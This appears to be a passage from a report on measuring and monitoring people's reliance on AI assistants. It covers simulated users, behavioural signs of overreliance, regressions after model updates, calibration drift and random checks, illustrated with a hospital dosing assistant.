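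Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

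The method can also reveal that an experiment could not have shown much. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from considering the participants' answers. A developer can discover this in a pilot study before paying for a full test. In the same data, telling people the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance loss to showing them a heatmap of important words, but smaller discrimination loss.

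It is hard to estimate what an ideal user could achieve. An analyst who treats every case as unique and fits the best choice to each one is using hindsight, which sets the ideal unreachably high. Guo and colleagues therefore also group similar cases and test the groups on separate data. A deployer could more simply choose a few types of case in advance. The method considers only the user's answer and the AI's, so for high-stakes work the analyst should add checking as a third option and include its cost.

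### Simulated users

Testing with a language model that plays the user would be much faster than testing with people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used such models to try to reproduce an experiment with 50 people. Participants saw only the start of an AI's answer, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look up the answer themselves. The questions came from five subjects.

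Mistral Small, the best of the simulated users, missed the human rates of reliance by 22.5 percentage points on average. When answers about law were strongly worded, people relied on the AI 83% of the time and Mistral Small 33%. Changing the wording from weak to strong raised reliance by 77 points among people but only about 32 in the simulation, so a developer using the simulation would have badly underestimated the effect of confident language. The simulation's estimates of how reliance differed between topics were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming that topic makes no difference would give a smaller error of 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with another 50 people would give an expected error of about 3.5.

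Giving the simulated users varied personalities did not solve the problem. For one model, it brought the overall rates closer to the human ones but made the differences between subjects less accurate.

The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better, but a developer would have to show this again after each update. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive releases of Llama with human survey data, and the newest matched the data least well, though on only 14 comparisons. For now, simulated users are no substitute for real ones when a developer is choosing a display.

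### Signs of overreliance in real use

Reliance is harder to measure after launch, because the developer no longer knows which answers are wrong and users don't record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Conversation makes it harder still. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or be influenced gradually over several turns. They suggest tracking how much of the AI's text users keep in their work, whether they verify it, and whether they reach their goal.

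The way people work with an AI's answer may help show when they are relying on it too much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. On the trip task, participants who kept more of the errors often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer tended to read the task carefully before turning to the AI, pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. On the ranking task, participants who relied heavily on the AI went back to its answer for each item, while others read it once and then worked alone.

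These are correlations, and most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks. The group that hesitated before asking the AI and then accepted its answer had only nine people. Copying an answer quickly is also sensible when it is right and easy to recognise as such. A hospital could use these patterns to decide which parts of the interface to examine, but they are too weak for judging individual pharmacists.

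In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, users were only slightly more likely to ask for support after a hedged answer. The ratio of users who asked to users who went ahead was 10% higher than after an unhedged one. Adding hedges may therefore do little to prompt visible checks, though the study was observational and can't establish this. Users also had little to inspect. Although 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.3% contained a web address.

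Users questioned answers more in some conversations than in others. In the tenth of conversations with the most questioning, among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users queried or disputed at least about 71% of answers. An average rate can therefore hide many users who never question anything. Pharmacists would normally look up a dose outside the chat, but if the interface has its own link to the dosing guide, it can at least record whether they open it.

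### When the system changes

A good test result may not hold after an update, which can raise average accuracy and still break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of several small open-weight models. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points. The new version corrected about 430 wrong answers, but it also gave wrong answers to 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. Many of these 365 were probably near-guesses, since the old model had tended to have low confidence in them. On easier mathematics problems, only 2.6% of right answers became wrong.

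Such changes matter to users who have learned where the system fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which players either accepted an AI's verdict on whether an object was defective or chose a safe alternative that earned nothing. Players could learn which kinds of objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors on other objects, they did worse than players whose AI was never updated. A pharmacist who has learned to trust the assistant's answers about adult patients would face the same problem if a better version started getting some of those answers wrong.

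A model's confidence doesn't reliably show which answers an update has broken. When Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's token-based confidence identified newly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82–0.85. Across all questions, the AUROC was 0.59–0.63, probably because the new model also had low confidence on many questions that both versions got wrong. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a deployer, who doesn't know in advance which old answers were right.

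The practical approach is to run the same set of marked cases on every new version. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change, and returning to the old version if results become clearly worse. *RADE* (2026) adds new cases that differ from the old ones, and a count of requests whose type of outcome has changed, such as from an answer to a refusal. Experts still have to mark the answers, because the count misses changes within an answer, such as from 5 mg to 50 mg.

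Calibration needs its own test. Extensive training after the initial phase often makes it worse, according to earlier work cited in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026). Using the same model in a new way can also make calibration worse. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error rose significantly over five turns of conversation for two of three models, so figures from single questions may not hold in a long chat. Changing the prompt can also make an old confidence threshold useless, as described earlier.

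| What changed | What to measure again | What to show until then |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Accuracy and calibration by type of case, AUROC, and which right answers became wrong | The old version, if available. Otherwise sources and an instruction to check every answer. |
| Single questions became long chats | Accuracy and calibration at later turns | No confidence figures after the first answer. |
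| Mix of cases | Accuracy on a fresh sample of each type | Accuracy by type, without the overall average. |
| Drug, guideline or reference data | The answer key, then accuracy on the affected cases | An instruction to check those cases, with no accuracy figure. |
| Display | How users respond | The old display. |

If the new version makes different kinds of errors, the developer should also repeat the user test. Users may not notice a decline. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it perform worse. The interface should therefore announce the change, for example with "New version since 3 December. No test results yet for children's doses. Check every dose."

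*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that recalibrating on just 50 marked examples from the new mix can restore most of a model's calibration, provided its ranking of answers still holds. But 50 examples can't establish high accuracy. Even if all 50 answers were right, the error rate could still be about 6%.

Some changes come without notice, so the developer also needs a routine check. Suppose experts mark 100 random "95% sure" answers each month, and the recorded error rate is 8%. Chance alone would produce 14 or more errors in about 3% of months, so 14 is a reasonable trigger for a full retest. If the error rate had risen to 15%, the check would have about a two-in-three chance of catching it each month.

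### Why records of checked answers mislead

The checks that staff make anyway can't replace a random sample, because staff may check only some kinds of answers. Suppose pharmacists check only the dosing assistant's 100 "80% sure" answers and find 28 errors. The accuracy in their log is 72%, although the assistant is right 90% of the time overall. Because the log leaves out the 900 "95% sure" answers, it would not change if an update doubled the errors among them from 72 to 144.

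Random checks of accepted answers fix this if the analyst weights them correctly. Suppose experts also check 90 of the 900 "95% sure" answers, chosen at random, and find 7 errors. Each of those 90 answers represents 10, so the estimated total is 28 + 7 × 10 = 98 errors, close to the true 100. The estimate is still rough, because 7 errors in 90 answers are compatible with an error rate from 4% to 15%, or about 34 to 137 errors among the 900. To narrow that range much, the hospital would have to check several hundred of these answers, which its pharmacists would otherwise never look at again.
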